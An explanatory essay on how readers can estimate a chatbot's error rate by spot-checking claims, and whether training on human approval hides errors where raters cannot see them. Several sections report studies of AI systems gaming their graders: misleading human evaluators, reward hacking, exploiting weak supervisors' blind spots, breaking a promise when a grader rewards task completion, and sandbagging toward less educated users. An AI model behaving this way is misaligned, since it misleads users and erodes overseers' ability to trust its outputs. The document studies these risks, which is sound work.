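Suppose the reader of the 20-claim Marie Curie biography finds all five familiar claims correct. Let *θ* be the share of such claims that the chatbot gets wrong. A reader who doesn't know *θ* can start from a *uniform prior*, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely and so implies an expected error rate of 50%.

If the reader notices every conflict with a known fact, all five claims pass with probability (1 − *θ*)^5. That is 59% if the chatbot gets a tenth of its claims wrong but only 3% if it gets half wrong, so five passes make low error rates much more plausible. Multiplying the prior by this probability, and rescaling so the total probability is 1, gives an updated distribution of 6(1 − *θ*)^5, with an average of 1/7, or about 14%. After *n* passes, the expected error rate is 1/(*n* + 2).

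The reader should therefore expect about two errors among the 15 unfamiliar claims. The chance that all 15 are true is only 29%.

Now suppose the reader notices only 60% of conflicts. A claim can pass because it is true or because the reader missed the error, so the chance of five passes becomes (1 − 0.6*θ*)^5. Even a chatbot that is wrong half the time would pass all five checks 17% of the time. The expected error rate for the unfamiliar claims rises to 23%, or about three and a half errors, and some of the five claims that passed may be wrong too.

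Supporting a claim that the error rate is low takes many more checks than most readers can make. The table uses the same uniform prior and assumes that the reader never finds an error.

| Target error rate | Checks for the expected rate to reach the target: perfect noticing | The same, noticing 60% | Checks to be 95% sure the rate is below the target: perfect noticing | The same, noticing 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
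| 10% | 8 | 15 | 28 | 48 |
| 5% | 18 | 32 | 58 | 98 |
| 1% | 98 | 165 | 298 | 497 |

A uniform prior is too pessimistic for anyone who has used a good chatbot. Suppose the reader's past experience is equivalent to having checked 20 claims and found two wrong. They would then expect 10% of the biography's claims to be false. Checking five claims and finding them all correct lowers this to 2/25, or 8%, so most of the reader's confidence in the biography comes from their past experience.

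### Why familiar claims are a biased sample

These figures, like any spot check, depend on errors being as common among the claims the reader knows about as among the rest. Suppose a chatbot gets 2% of well-known facts and 20% of obscure ones wrong, and the reader knows only well-known facts. All five familiar claims will be right 90% of the time, while the 15 obscure ones will contain three errors on average. Knowing more well-known facts doesn't help. A reader who checked 50 of them would typically find one mistake and estimate an error rate of about 2%, which is right for well-known facts but ten times too low for obscure ones.

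The two rates can differ without anyone intending it, even if the model is never trained on human approval. A widely known fact usually appears many times in a model's training data, while an obscure one may appear only once or twice. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on rare facts, reports that accuracy falls as facts get rarer, and that models often produce fluent false statements about them instead of expressing uncertainty. The style of an answer therefore gives the reader little warning of an error.

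In tests of individual facts, accuracy drops steeply as the facts get more obscure. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) tested 201 models on questions at seven levels of obscurity. The best models correctly answered nearly everything on the two easiest levels, but only about 22–28% on the hardest. Some of this drop comes from the test's design, because Li sorted the questions partly by which models could answer them. The hardest level consists of questions that one of Google's strongest models got wrong. The questions also test memory, so a chatbot that searches the web might do much better.

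In *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) avoided the circularity by measuring fame separately. They had GPT-5 write about 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models, grouped by how often people had viewed their English Wikipedia pages. Another model then split each answer into claims and checked whether the subject's Wikipedia article supported them.

| Subject | Claims with support: best-known group | Middle group | Obscure group |
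|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | 74% | 63% | 50% |
| Natural disasters | 88% | 85% | 63% |
| Car models | 77% | 72% | 63% |

A claim the checker finds no support for may still be true. The checker rejected GPT-5's claim that Tropical Storm Edouard never reached hurricane strength, then accepted it when the claim was also checked against other pages that linked to the storm's article. When the checker could also use Wikipedia search results, the gap between the best-known and obscure groups shrank from 14–25 percentage points to 8–14, and the true gap could be even smaller.

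A simpler test by Braslavski and colleagues didn't need a model to judge anything. They compared the river lengths GPT-5 gave with those in Wikidata, a public database. The typical error was 51 km for the best-known rivers and 99 km for the obscure ones, although the obscure rivers are generally shorter. (Wikidata has errors of its own. It listed the Chicago River as 1.6 miles long, where Wikipedia had 156.)

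However, a model can be nearly as accurate about obscure subjects as about popular ones. *Beyond Questions* (2026) compared 600 subjects, measuring popularity by the number of Wikidata statements about each. For GPT-5.4, a 2026 model from OpenAI, 76% of statements about the least popular group were correct, compared with 79% for the most popular. The main difference was that GPT-5.4 gave more of the relevant facts about popular subjects. Accuracy varied more for DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model, from 51% for the least popular group to 63% for the most popular. So some models may respond to an obscure subject mostly by leaving facts out, which is much less of a problem for a spot check than making them up.

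*LLMpedia* (2026) raises a further difficulty. The researchers randomly sampled 1,000 articles from about a million encyclopedia articles written by GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5. Wikipedia covered 567 of the subjects. For those, 68.4% of claims were true, 1.2% were false and the rest couldn't be verified from the evidence. For subjects missing from Wikipedia but with usable evidence elsewhere on the web, 57.6% were true and 0.6% were false.

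The share of claims that nobody could settle rose from 30.5% for better-known subjects to 41.8% for obscure ones, while the share known to be false didn't rise. If a tenth of the unsettled claims in each group were false, the total error rates would be 4.3% and 4.8%. If unsettled claims about obscure subjects were false more often, the gap could be large.

Except for Li's, these studies compare famous subjects with obscure ones, whereas every claim in the Curie biography is about the same famous person. The same pattern probably holds within a single answer, though, because her Nobel Prizes appear in far more documents than the details of her childhood.

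More capable models won't necessarily be more evenly reliable. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) compares an AI's knowledge to a bridge, where the supports are questions it can answer and the spans are gaps where it has to extrapolate. If the spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres, the average is 5 metres, but someone crossing spends 80% of the distance on the long ones. Doubling the number of supports shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, and the long ones still make up 80% of the distance. This is a theoretical model, not a measurement, but it shows how average accuracy can improve while remaining just as uneven. If the facts a reader knows tend to sit near the supports, checking them reveals little about the AI's answers in the middle of a long span.

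### How people generalise from one answer to another

People don't treat every correct answer as evidence about everything else. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied what they call the *human generalization function*, the way people use a model's answer to one question to predict its answer to another. They asked people how likely a language model was to get a question right, showed them how it had answered a different question, and let them revise their prediction. They gathered 18,972 of these judgments, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard collections, on subjects from law to arithmetic.

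For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their prediction. The researchers therefore focused on pairs that seemed likely to change people's minds, and trained a small language model to predict when this would happen. The model predicted that people would revise their prediction 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. For example, a wrong answer about chemistry was likely to affect what people expected on a question about metabolism, while a right answer about a TV sitcom had little effect on what they expected in arithmetic.

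Reacting more to errors than to correct claims makes sense for anyone who expects most answers to be right. The reader who first expected 10% of claims to be false would raise that estimate to 14% after one error, but lower it only to 9.5% after one correct claim.

Trusting an AI only on questions similar to those it got right can also fail, because questions that look alike to people may differ for a model. After seeing Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, correctly track players swapping positions on a soccer team, people became more confident that it would answer an almost identical question correctly, but it got that question wrong.

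Vafa and colleagues also scored eight models on how well each one's performance matched what people would expect of it. GPT-4 had the best match for a user willing to rely on any answer that seems more than 50% likely to be right, but the worst for a user who requires 99%, because people became too confident in it. The 99% scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 on a scale of 0 to 1 and relied on predicted human reactions, so they are better evidence that GPT-4 lost its lead than that it came last.

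Difficulty also affects what people infer. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people expect problems that are hard for humans to be hard for AI too. On their 414 school maths problems, people averaged 67% and ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, scored 82%. ChatGPT's success on a problem was unrelated to how many people got it wrong.

The researchers paid 222 people to predict a random person's performance and 911 to predict ChatGPT's. When the share of people who failed a problem was 10 points higher, participants lowered their forecast by about 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. So they relied on how hard a problem was for people about half as much when predicting ChatGPT, when they should have ignored it. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after it failed an easy problem than a hard one, and gained more after it solved a hard problem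 than an easy one.

In a second experiment, 117 people made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a human or an AI, and after each one they saw whether their choice had succeeded. The AI was right 66% of the time on both easy and hard problems, while humans were right on 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. The best policy was to use the AI only for the hard problems. But when the AI had a name and a chatty style, 34% of participants ended up using it for everything, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box".

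Dreyfuss and Raux then showed 905 current or expectant parents some useless answers from a real parenting chatbot. Some answers misunderstood the question in a way a person might, such as explaining where to install a car seat when asked which brand to buy. Others were much further off. Parents rated both kinds equally useless. But 49% of those who saw the more understandable mistakes later chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the stranger ones.

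For facts, unlike these maths problems, human difficulty is probably a reasonable guide to what a chatbot will get right, since obscure facts are hard for both people and models. Someone who applied this guide to the Curie biography would give the chatbot little credit for knowing about her Nobel Prizes. But if the reader happens to know an obscure fact and the chatbot gets it right, the reader may conclude that it knows everything easier, although getting one obscure fact right doesn't guarantee that it will get the next one right. None of these experiments tested how people generalise between claims within a long answer.

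Later findings on how much difficulty matters are mixed. In the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, people's stated expectations of AI fell more after failures on easy diagrams than on hard ones, but the amount they would pay to use the tool didn't differ significantly. Failures on easy tasks may surprise people without changing what they do.

There is better evidence that people form one overall impression of an AI. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI's different abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they weren't. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use one simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. Its accuracy was different for each task. For every 10 points higher someone's estimate of the AI's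 accuracy was at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was 3–4 points higher.

Within a task, people revised their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as fast as Bayes' rule requires. In a spot check, slow updating limits both how much a reader's trust rises after finding a few correct claims and how much it falls after catching an error.

### Finding errors and trusting the rest anyway

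The opposite mistake is to catch a source's errors on one subject and then trust it on others. In a speech, the novelist Michael Crichton (2002) described someone who finds a newspaper article on their own field badly wrong, then turns the page and believes the foreign news. He called this the "Gell-Mann Amnesia effect", after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann.

The web developer Dave Rupert (2026) applies the remark to AI, saying it seems like a genius until you ask it about something you know. He calls the effect "pretty well documented", but neither he nor Crichton tested it.

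If the effect is real, it can lead to serious mistakes. A reader who starts with a uniform prior over the chatbot's error rate and finds two errors among five familiar claims should expect 3/7, or 43%, of the remaining claims to be wrong. If the chatbot is worse on obscure facts, that estimate is too low.

Trusting a chatbot more outside one's own field is sometimes reasonable rather than a case of Gell-Mann amnesia. A plant pathologist may ask a chatbot about resistance genes in bananas and then ask for the basics of contract law. The chatbot may be less reliable on the first question because it is much more obscure. Experts also notice small inaccuracies in their own field that wouldn't matter to a beginner.

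The experiments only partly fit Crichton's account. In the study by Vafa and colleagues, people were more likely to change their minds after wrong answers than after right ones, whereas Crichton described people forgetting errors. But they rarely applied what they learned to unrelated questions, so an expert who notices errors in one field might well ignore them when reading about another.

### When a spot check works

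Some nonfiction readers do *epistemic spot checks*, researching a few claims from a book to decide how far to trust the rest. This is better than relying on anchor facts because readers can check claims beyond what they already know. But one practitioner described catching a historical mistake only because they already knew that China was ahead of Europe in almost everything in the middle of the last millennium. Without that knowledge, they could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion, and a procedure that always caught such mistakes would have taken far longer.

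Another reader suggested checking the arguments instead, since spotting a fallacy can take less knowledge of the subject than spotting a false fact. The practitioner replied that this can expose an unreliable author but can't fully establish that an author is reliable, because a valid argument may rest on false assumptions.

A reader can use a spot check to judge the rest of an answer if they pick claims at random and check them against a reliable outside source. Random selection makes an obscure claim as likely to be checked as a familiar one, so the reader doesn't have to assume that both kinds are equally accurate.

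If both errors in the Curie biography are among the 15 unfamiliar claims, the reader can't find either by checking anchor facts. If they pick five of those 15 claims at random and verify each one correctly, they have a 57% chance of finding at least one error. If all five are right, the estimated chance that any given one of the other ten is wrong is one in seven, assuming the uniform prior.

Most answers are too short to provide the 58 checks, all finding no errors, needed to be 95% sure that fewer than 5% of claims are false. A regular user could reach that number over time by looking up three randomly chosen claims a day, which would give 60 in 20 days. The result would apply only to the same model and similar questions.

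The lookups also have to be reliable, and they may not be. Freelancers in a study by Recchia and colleagues grew more confident in wrong answers after researching them online. The reader should keep a separate count of the claims they can't settle. Replacing those with claims that are easier to verify would bring back the original bias, because the easiest claims to verify are often the ones that many documents repeat.

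## Could training leave or move errors to where checkers cannot see them?

Training on human approval can easily leave errors where checkers cannot see them. It might also add errors there, but the evidence for that is weaker. In the most relevant experiment, checkers accepted many more wrong programs after training, although it isn't clear that the programs contained more hidden mistakes. Critics also found serious flaws in a companion experiment on reading comprehension.

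### What happens to 100 claims

Suppose a chatbot's answers contain 100 claims, 10 of them wrong, and the people rating the answers know facts that let them check 25 of the claims. If the errors fall at random, on average 2.5 will be among those 25 claims and 7.5 among the other 75. For simplicity, suppose the raters notice every error that contradicts a fact they know.

Training on the raters' judgments gradually removes the 2.5 errors they can see and leaves the 7.5 they can't. The total falls by a quarter, so the answers have improved. But the raters now find no errors, although 10% of the claims they can't check are still wrong.

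This selective correction doesn't require intent, or that the model have any information about the raters or what they know. If raters noticed visible errors less often, they would penalize them less often, and training would remove them more slowly. But it would still remove them, and raters would still miss the hidden errors.

Selective correction also makes spot checks misleading, even for a model that started out equally accurate about familiar and obscure facts.

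Error displacement requires the number of hidden errors to rise above 7.5.

| What training does | Visible errors | Hidden errors | Total | Error rate among checkable claims | Share of errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2.5 | 7.5 | 10 | 10% | 75% |
| Removes a quarter of all errors | 1.9 | 5.6 | 7.5 | 7.5% | 75% |
| Selective correction | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0% | 100% |
| Displacement, same total | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0% | 100% |
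| Displacement, higher total | 0 | 12 | 12 | 0% | 100% |

The last three rows look identical to the raters, but the chatbot has improved in one, is no better in another, and has become worse in the last.

### Why hidden errors might score better than the truth

Hidden errors could increase if raters prefer specific answers to vague ones. Suppose a specific claim earns one point, or loses four if a rater catches an error in it, while a vague but true claim earns nothing. The model can offer a specific detail that has a 50% chance of being right.

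If the raters know the subject, the guess loses 1.5 points on average (half of +1 plus half of −4), so the model scores higher by staying vague. If they don't know the subject, nobody objects, and the guess earns a point whether or not it is true. A reward based on the truth would discourage guessing in both cases.

Training on the raters' scores would therefore make the model more cautious on subjects the raters know and less cautious on subjects they don't. If it turned five vague, true claims among the 75 into specific guesses, about 2.5 of the guesses would be wrong, raising the number of hidden errors from 7.5 to 10.

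Those scores are invented, but Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, prove a more general result. They consider a person who sees only part of what an AI system did and forms a belief about the rest. Standard RLHF then favors behavior that looks best to that person on average. Call the true average quality *J* and the apparent quality *J*<sub>obs</sub>. The difference between them is how much the person overestimates the work, on average, minus how much they underestimate it:

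*J*<sub>obs</sub> − *J* = average overestimate − average underestimate

When the behavior that looks best is not the best, it has a higher *J*<sub>obs</sub> and a lower *J* than the best behavior, so the gap on the left must be larger. That can happen only if the person overestimates more, underestimates less, or both.

Lang and colleagues call the first result *deceptive inflation*. In one of their examples, a software assistant hides error messages so that a failed installation looks clean. They call the second *overjustification*, where an AI gives up real quality to avoid looking worse than it is. For example, a chatbot might leave out the true claim that the banana plant is a herb, because too many raters wrongly object to it.

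The theorem doesn't predict how large either effect will be, or whether real training gets close enough to the optimum for the result to matter. It also assumes that the person's beliefs are fixed. Someone who knew exactly how the system tended to behave and reasoned perfectly about it would not be fooled on average, but the researchers consider that unrealistic.

### How to tell the two apart

As the table shows, a rise in the false acceptance rate doesn't prove displacement. Before training, raters miss 7.5 of the 10 errors, or 75%. Selective correction removes the 2.5 they catch, so they miss all of the remaining 7.5, and the rate rises to 100% with no new errors.

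To tell whether training left hidden errors in place or added to them, researchers need to count the errors among claims the raters can't check, before and after training. The count must come from experts or an answer key that played no part in the reward. If it stays at 7.5, training has only corrected errors the raters can check. A rise would mean that training has added hidden errors.

The researchers should also find out what the raters know before showing them any answers. Otherwise they might classify an error as hidden when a rater knew the relevant fact and overlooked it. And they need a second model trained the same way but rewarded for actual correctness, because hidden errors might increase for an unrelated reason, such as longer answers.

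All this would take a lot of expert time. In the example where errors move but their total stays the same, the error rate among the 75 uncheckable claims rises from 10% to 13.3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, experts would have to verify about 1,450 such claims from each version of the model.

Hidden errors are easier to look for in programming, because researchers can run tests that the model's reward didn't include. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for *reward hacking* (getting a high score without doing the intended task), sorts programs by whether they pass the visible tests and the held-out ones. Held-out tests still miss some reward hacking. In three cases, an AI coding agent used a shortcut that passed both sets without solving the general problem.

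*Countdown-Code* (2026) cautions that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones isn't enough to establish reward hacking, because the program may contain an honest mistake. Whatever the motive, the question of where errors end up depends on whether these hidden failures become more common.

### Programs that passed the checkers' tests

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the nearest direct test. In a pilot study, people checking a program relied heavily on a few simple tests, an average of 2.4 each. The researchers therefore trained a small programming model with a reward for passing just the two simplest tests for each problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for its problem, of which there were about 34.

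The two tests stand in for the raters' anchor facts, and they imitated human judgment well. The reward correlated with people's ratings at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one person's ratings and another's. True correctness correlated with the ratings at only 0.49.

Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering then judged programs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests on it. They earned $9 for a confident right answer and $1 for a confident wrong one.

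After the model was trained, the students approved 14.3 percentage points more of its programs, but the programs were barely more likely to be correct. The share of incorrect programs that the students approved rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. They put in no less effort, spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests.

Wen and colleagues calculated the false acceptance rate only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. This rules out the simplest kind of selective correction, in which training fixes some wrong programs and leaves the others unchanged. The fixed programs would have dropped out of the comparison, and the students would have judged the same wrong programs both times. The rate would then not have risen, but it did, so the wrong programs themselves must have changed.

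But a program can have more than one bug. Suppose it crashes on a simple input and also fails on a very large one. If training removes only the crash, the program is still wrong, but it now passes the tests a student is likely to write. More wrong programs then pass, even though training added no hidden bugs. The experiment therefore shows displacement if we count wrong programs, but it might show selective correction if we count bugs.

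To settle this, we would need to know how many of the benchmark's tests the wrong programs failed, on average, before and after training. The paper reports test results only for individual examples, and these are mixed. In one pair of programs, the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program. In another pair, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the original model's passed none.

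The trained model's wrong programs could pass all of a student's three to five tests, while the original model's wrong programs usually failed the first. The paper doesn't report how often the wrong programs passed every test.

Some other changes are easier to classify. The trained model made fewer of the obvious slips that students look for first, such as reading past the end of a list, and this counts as selective correction. It also wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Students who can't follow the code have to rely on tests, so this change can lower the noticing rate without adding a bug.

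The researchers also trained a model with a reward for passing all the benchmark's tests, and had people judge its work on 160 of the original 250 problems. Its programs became more correct, and false acceptance rose much less. This suggests that the incomplete reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused most of the problem.

The students all knew how to program, so the experiment mainly tested what they could check in ten minutes. It didn't include checkers who knew little about programming, who might do worse.

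### The same wrong answer with a better argument

In a second task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, with the story in front of them, had three minutes to decide whether the model was right. The researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers.

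| Task and reward | False acceptance before training | After training | Change in approval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 |
| Stories, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 |
| Stories, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 |

With the first of the story rewards, people misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers, which is worse than flipping a coin.

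Training hadn't moved these errors. There were only two possible answers, so when both versions of the model were wrong, they had chosen the same wrong answer and differed only in their arguments. Wen and colleagues found that the trained model invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics, and argued more consistently. The original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which anyone could notice without knowing the story.

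When the researchers rewarded the model only for choosing the right answer, its accuracy improved but its arguments were generally unconvincing, and people often said they were unsure. Leaving people unsure is better than leaving them confidently wrong, though most raters would probably score it poorly.

### The critics' corrected run

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found two major problems with the story task. The reward model never saw the story, so it could not tell which answer was right, and the model in training saw only the opening. When they asked GPT-4o to compare the shortened stories with the full ones, it judged that about 86–88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

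Usually neither a model in that position nor its judge can determine the answer, so about the only way for the model to raise its score is to sound more convincing.

Chandna and colleagues first repeated the training with the original code and the general reward model. As in the original, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They also noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

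They then gave the full story to both the model and its judge, so they had to replace Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering and rewrote the judge's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to 50%.

The researchers had changed several things at once, so they ran another version that kept the new model and instructions but again removed most of the story. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. So the missing text explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but the original result also depended on the older model or its instructions.

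The original researchers replied that they had limited the reward model's information on purpose, because real people don't have time to read a long article before judging each answer. They added that many companies still have to shorten texts in training. They also said they had never told the model to deceive people or directly rewarded it for doing so.

This defense is reasonable for the reward model, which resembles a rater with no anchor facts, but less convincing for the model in training. The most worrying possibility is that a model knows the truth and learns to say something else, and testing a model that hasn't seen the story can't show whether that happens. Still, people ask chatbots about obscure facts that neither the chatbot nor the raters know. In such cases, training might well reward confident invention, much as it did here.

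The critics didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows how people would have judged the corrected model's arguments. They didn't rerun the programming experiment either, but they found that about a third of its problem descriptions were also cut off and that the model's programs were limited to 384 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). This limit may have encouraged denser code, which could explain some of the loss of readability. The critics said they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws accounted for most of the programming result.

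That seems right, because the reward's main weakness in the programming task was deliberate. It covered only the two simplest tests, as a hurried person would. The rise from 29.6% to 47.9% is therefore still the best available evidence that training on incomplete checks produces errors that people miss. But it comes from one small model and ten students, and the increase in the students' overall error rate was barely statistically significant. The story results are a poor guide to well-run training.

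Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has already happened in commercial systems that learned from users' reactions. But they object that this experiment shows little about how strong the effect is when developers train on feedback from hired raters.

### When the supervisor is another AI

Establishing everything a person knows is hard, but testing what an AI model knows is much easier. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) took advantage of this by having weaker AI models supervise stronger ones. The models had to say which of two replies was less harmful. A model counted as knowing the answer if it gave the right choice at least 75% confidence.

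The researchers trained each strong model on its supervisor's choices, once normally and once with a conflicting goal, such as being helpful. In the first set of experiments, roughly 20% to more than 50% of the errors that appeared only with the conflicting goal were on questions that the strong model could answer and its supervisor couldn't.

Those percentages mean little unless we know what share of the test questions fell in the supervisor's blind spot. If 30% did, then 30% of the new errors would fall there by chance. Yang and colleagues compared the two shares for one supervisor across increasingly strong models, and found that the blind spot's share of new errors grew faster than its share of questions.

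The researchers interpret this as strong models deceiving weak ones, but there is a simpler explanation. A supervisor's choices are least reliable where it lacks knowledge, so they do least to counteract the conflicting goal there. Errors would collect in those areas even if the strong model had no idea what the supervisor didn't know. This is still a form of displacement, although the researchers introduced the pressure to make errors. In runs without a conflicting goal, they couldn't separate deception from the effect of the supervisor's own mistakes.

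Displacement matters in practice only if it carries over to questions outside the training data. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied this in 814 training runs in which small language models learned to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know", with rewards from various automated graders.

One grader accepted an arbitrary but fixed 35% of all possible wrong answers. After a model was trained with this grader, the grader accepted 83–85% of the model's wrong answers to the training questions but only 35–36% of its wrong answers to new ones, no better than chance. The model had memorized individual errors that earned a reward. The results were nearly the same with real AI judges. Each judge accepted wrong answers from the model trained with it more often than other judges did, by 34 percentage points on the training questions but only 3 points on new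 ones.

If a grader's blind spots follow no pattern, a model can't exploit them on new questions, because nothing in the question or in its own answer indicates where they are. With human raters, the obscurity of a fact may be a clue, since people generally know famous facts better than obscure ones, but Yue and Vance didn't test human raters. They did find that a grader's preferences about the form of an answer carried over to new questions. When the grader rewarded long answers, the model gave longer ones in all eight runs.

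A grader's false alarms can also teach a model to withhold correct answers. One strict judge rejected 11 of 12 correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training with this judge, a model that had known 187 other capitals of this kind answered "I don't know" when asked about 98% of them. When the researchers blocked that phrase, the model got 94% of the refused capitals right, so it hadn't forgotten most of them. If human raters have the same effect, their mistaken beliefs could make a chatbot withhold true claims about a whole category, and the raters would be unlikely to notice what was missing.

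### Do models learn to side with their grader?

A model might learn to work out what its grader rewards instead of learning separate habits for separate subjects. This is hard to detect, because a model that optimizes for its grader's approval will behave the same as one that optimizes for doing the task well whenever the grader rewards good work.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell whether a model cares more about its grader or its users. They made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of thousands of invented documents. In one set, the grader preferred one style of code and the users preferred another. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. If each copy then writes code in the style its supposed grader prefers, the model cares more about the grader than about the users.

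The researchers applied this method to four snapshots from one training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later snapshots sided with the grader more strongly, whether the documents described a conflict between the grader and users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. When the conflict was between two of those other three, the results changed comparatively little over the run.

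They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then needed the tool to finish its task. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Snapshot | Broke its promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference (points) |
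|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late snapshot broke its promise nearly as often before it read any documents as afterward, so the documents didn't teach it to be dishonest. It became much more honest when it believed the grader would reward honesty.

A model like this might not need a pattern of past rewards to work out what a grader will miss. It could consider which claims the grader is likely to check, and perhaps even what a particular user knows. But this is speculation. The graders in these experiments were automated, the tasks were mostly short programming problems, and all the o3 snapshots came from a single training run. Højmark and colleagues also didn't measure whether the model made more errors where its grader couldn't see them.

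These results suggest that experts could undercount hidden errors. A model that detects an expert assessment may treat the experts as its new graders and make fewer errors than usual. Researchers could reduce this risk by sampling answers the model had already given to ordinary users.

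## Could a model give worse answers to the people least able to check them?

A model could do this, but there is little evidence that today's chatbots identify people who can't check an answer and then give them less accurate ones. In a simulation, researchers trained a model that gave harmful advice mainly to users with gullible-sounding profiles. Some models from 2024 were also less accurate when a user seemed poorly educated or wrote imperfect English, but this effect varied greatly in size between models and may have come from imitation or confusion.

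### What targeting would take

Hidden errors can collect in subjects that raters know little about. They could also collect in answers to particular people. Suppose a plant pathologist and a newcomer to the subject both ask a chatbot about Panama disease. For training to make the newcomer's answer worse because the newcomer can't check it, three things must be true:

1. The model can infer what each user knows.
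2. The accuracy of its answers varies with that inference.
3. Training rewards the variation.

In the previous section's scoring example, guessing a detail instead of staying vague lost 1.5 points on average with people who knew the subject and gained one point with people who didn't. Guessing therefore raises the expected score whenever the chance that the user can't check is above 60%.

Suppose 70% of users can't check a model's answers. If the model can't tell which users these are, it scores best by guessing with everyone, and the other 30% will catch its mistakes and complain. Once it can tell users apart, it scores best by guessing only with those who won't notice, so the users who could have complained see no errors.

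### Can a model tell what a user knows?

A model can estimate a user's expertise fairly well if it already has information about that user. In *ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026), 40 students used a chatbot to research topics in chemistry, computer science and business. They rated their own expertise on each of their queries (1,270 in total) from 1 (novice) to 5 (expert). GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, predicted these ratings with an average error of 0.49 levels when given ten of the same student's other queries and their ratings. Adding data on typing, such as pauses and deletions, reduced the error to 0.40.

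Just over half the queries were rated "novice", so always guessing "novice" would give an average error of about 0.95. Four earlier methods, which didn't use rated examples in this way, did worse, with average errors of 1.16 to 1.35. GPT-4.1 also did worse when its ten examples came from other people.

A single question may reveal very little about a user's expertise. Cao and Huang (2026), in *Clarify User Expertise*, asked two models to place users at one of five levels based on one query, and the models were right 16–22% of the time, which is about chance. This test was very hard because the queries were ready-made exam questions that a user at any level might ask. When the chatbot could first ask the user questions (1.2 on average), accuracy rose to 77–87% with simulated users. It was 56–77% with real people playing someone at an assigned level.

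These experiments asked a model to estimate expertise. It is harder to establish whether models do so unprompted. Researchers had found that a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could identify a user's education level with 96% accuracy from conversations with Llama 2. However, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) shows that a classifier given only the words of those conversations reaches 97%, so the probe's success doesn't establish that the model had estimated the user's education. AI models also played the part of the users, and they may have been easier to classify than real people.

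Changing a model's internal activity is more informative than reading it. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) compared small models' activity on sentences like "I'm just starting to learn about this topic" with that on sentences an expert might write. Pushing a model's activity towards the expert side made it answer career questions in more complex language, and pushing it the other way made the language simpler. Mentioning that the user worked in a relevant profession also moved the activity towards the expert side.

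Even small models seem to have something like an estimate of the user's expertise that affects how they write. Fuentes and Mueller didn't test whether it affects accuracy. Using simpler language with a beginner is usually helpful, and Park and colleagues found that matching answers to students' stated expertise raised satisfaction from 3.71 to 4.36 out of 5. Developers therefore have a good reason to improve this ability, whatever else it might be used for.

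### Do less educated users get less accurate answers?

Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) reported in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* that models gave less truthful answers to a user described as "very uneducated" than to one described as "very educated". They called this *sandbagging*. They added a short biography of the user before each question, and took the questions from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

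This was a narrow test, and the models weren't publicly available. The researchers also didn't report how the models did without a user biography, so it's unclear whether the uneducated user got worse answers than usual or the educated user got better ones.

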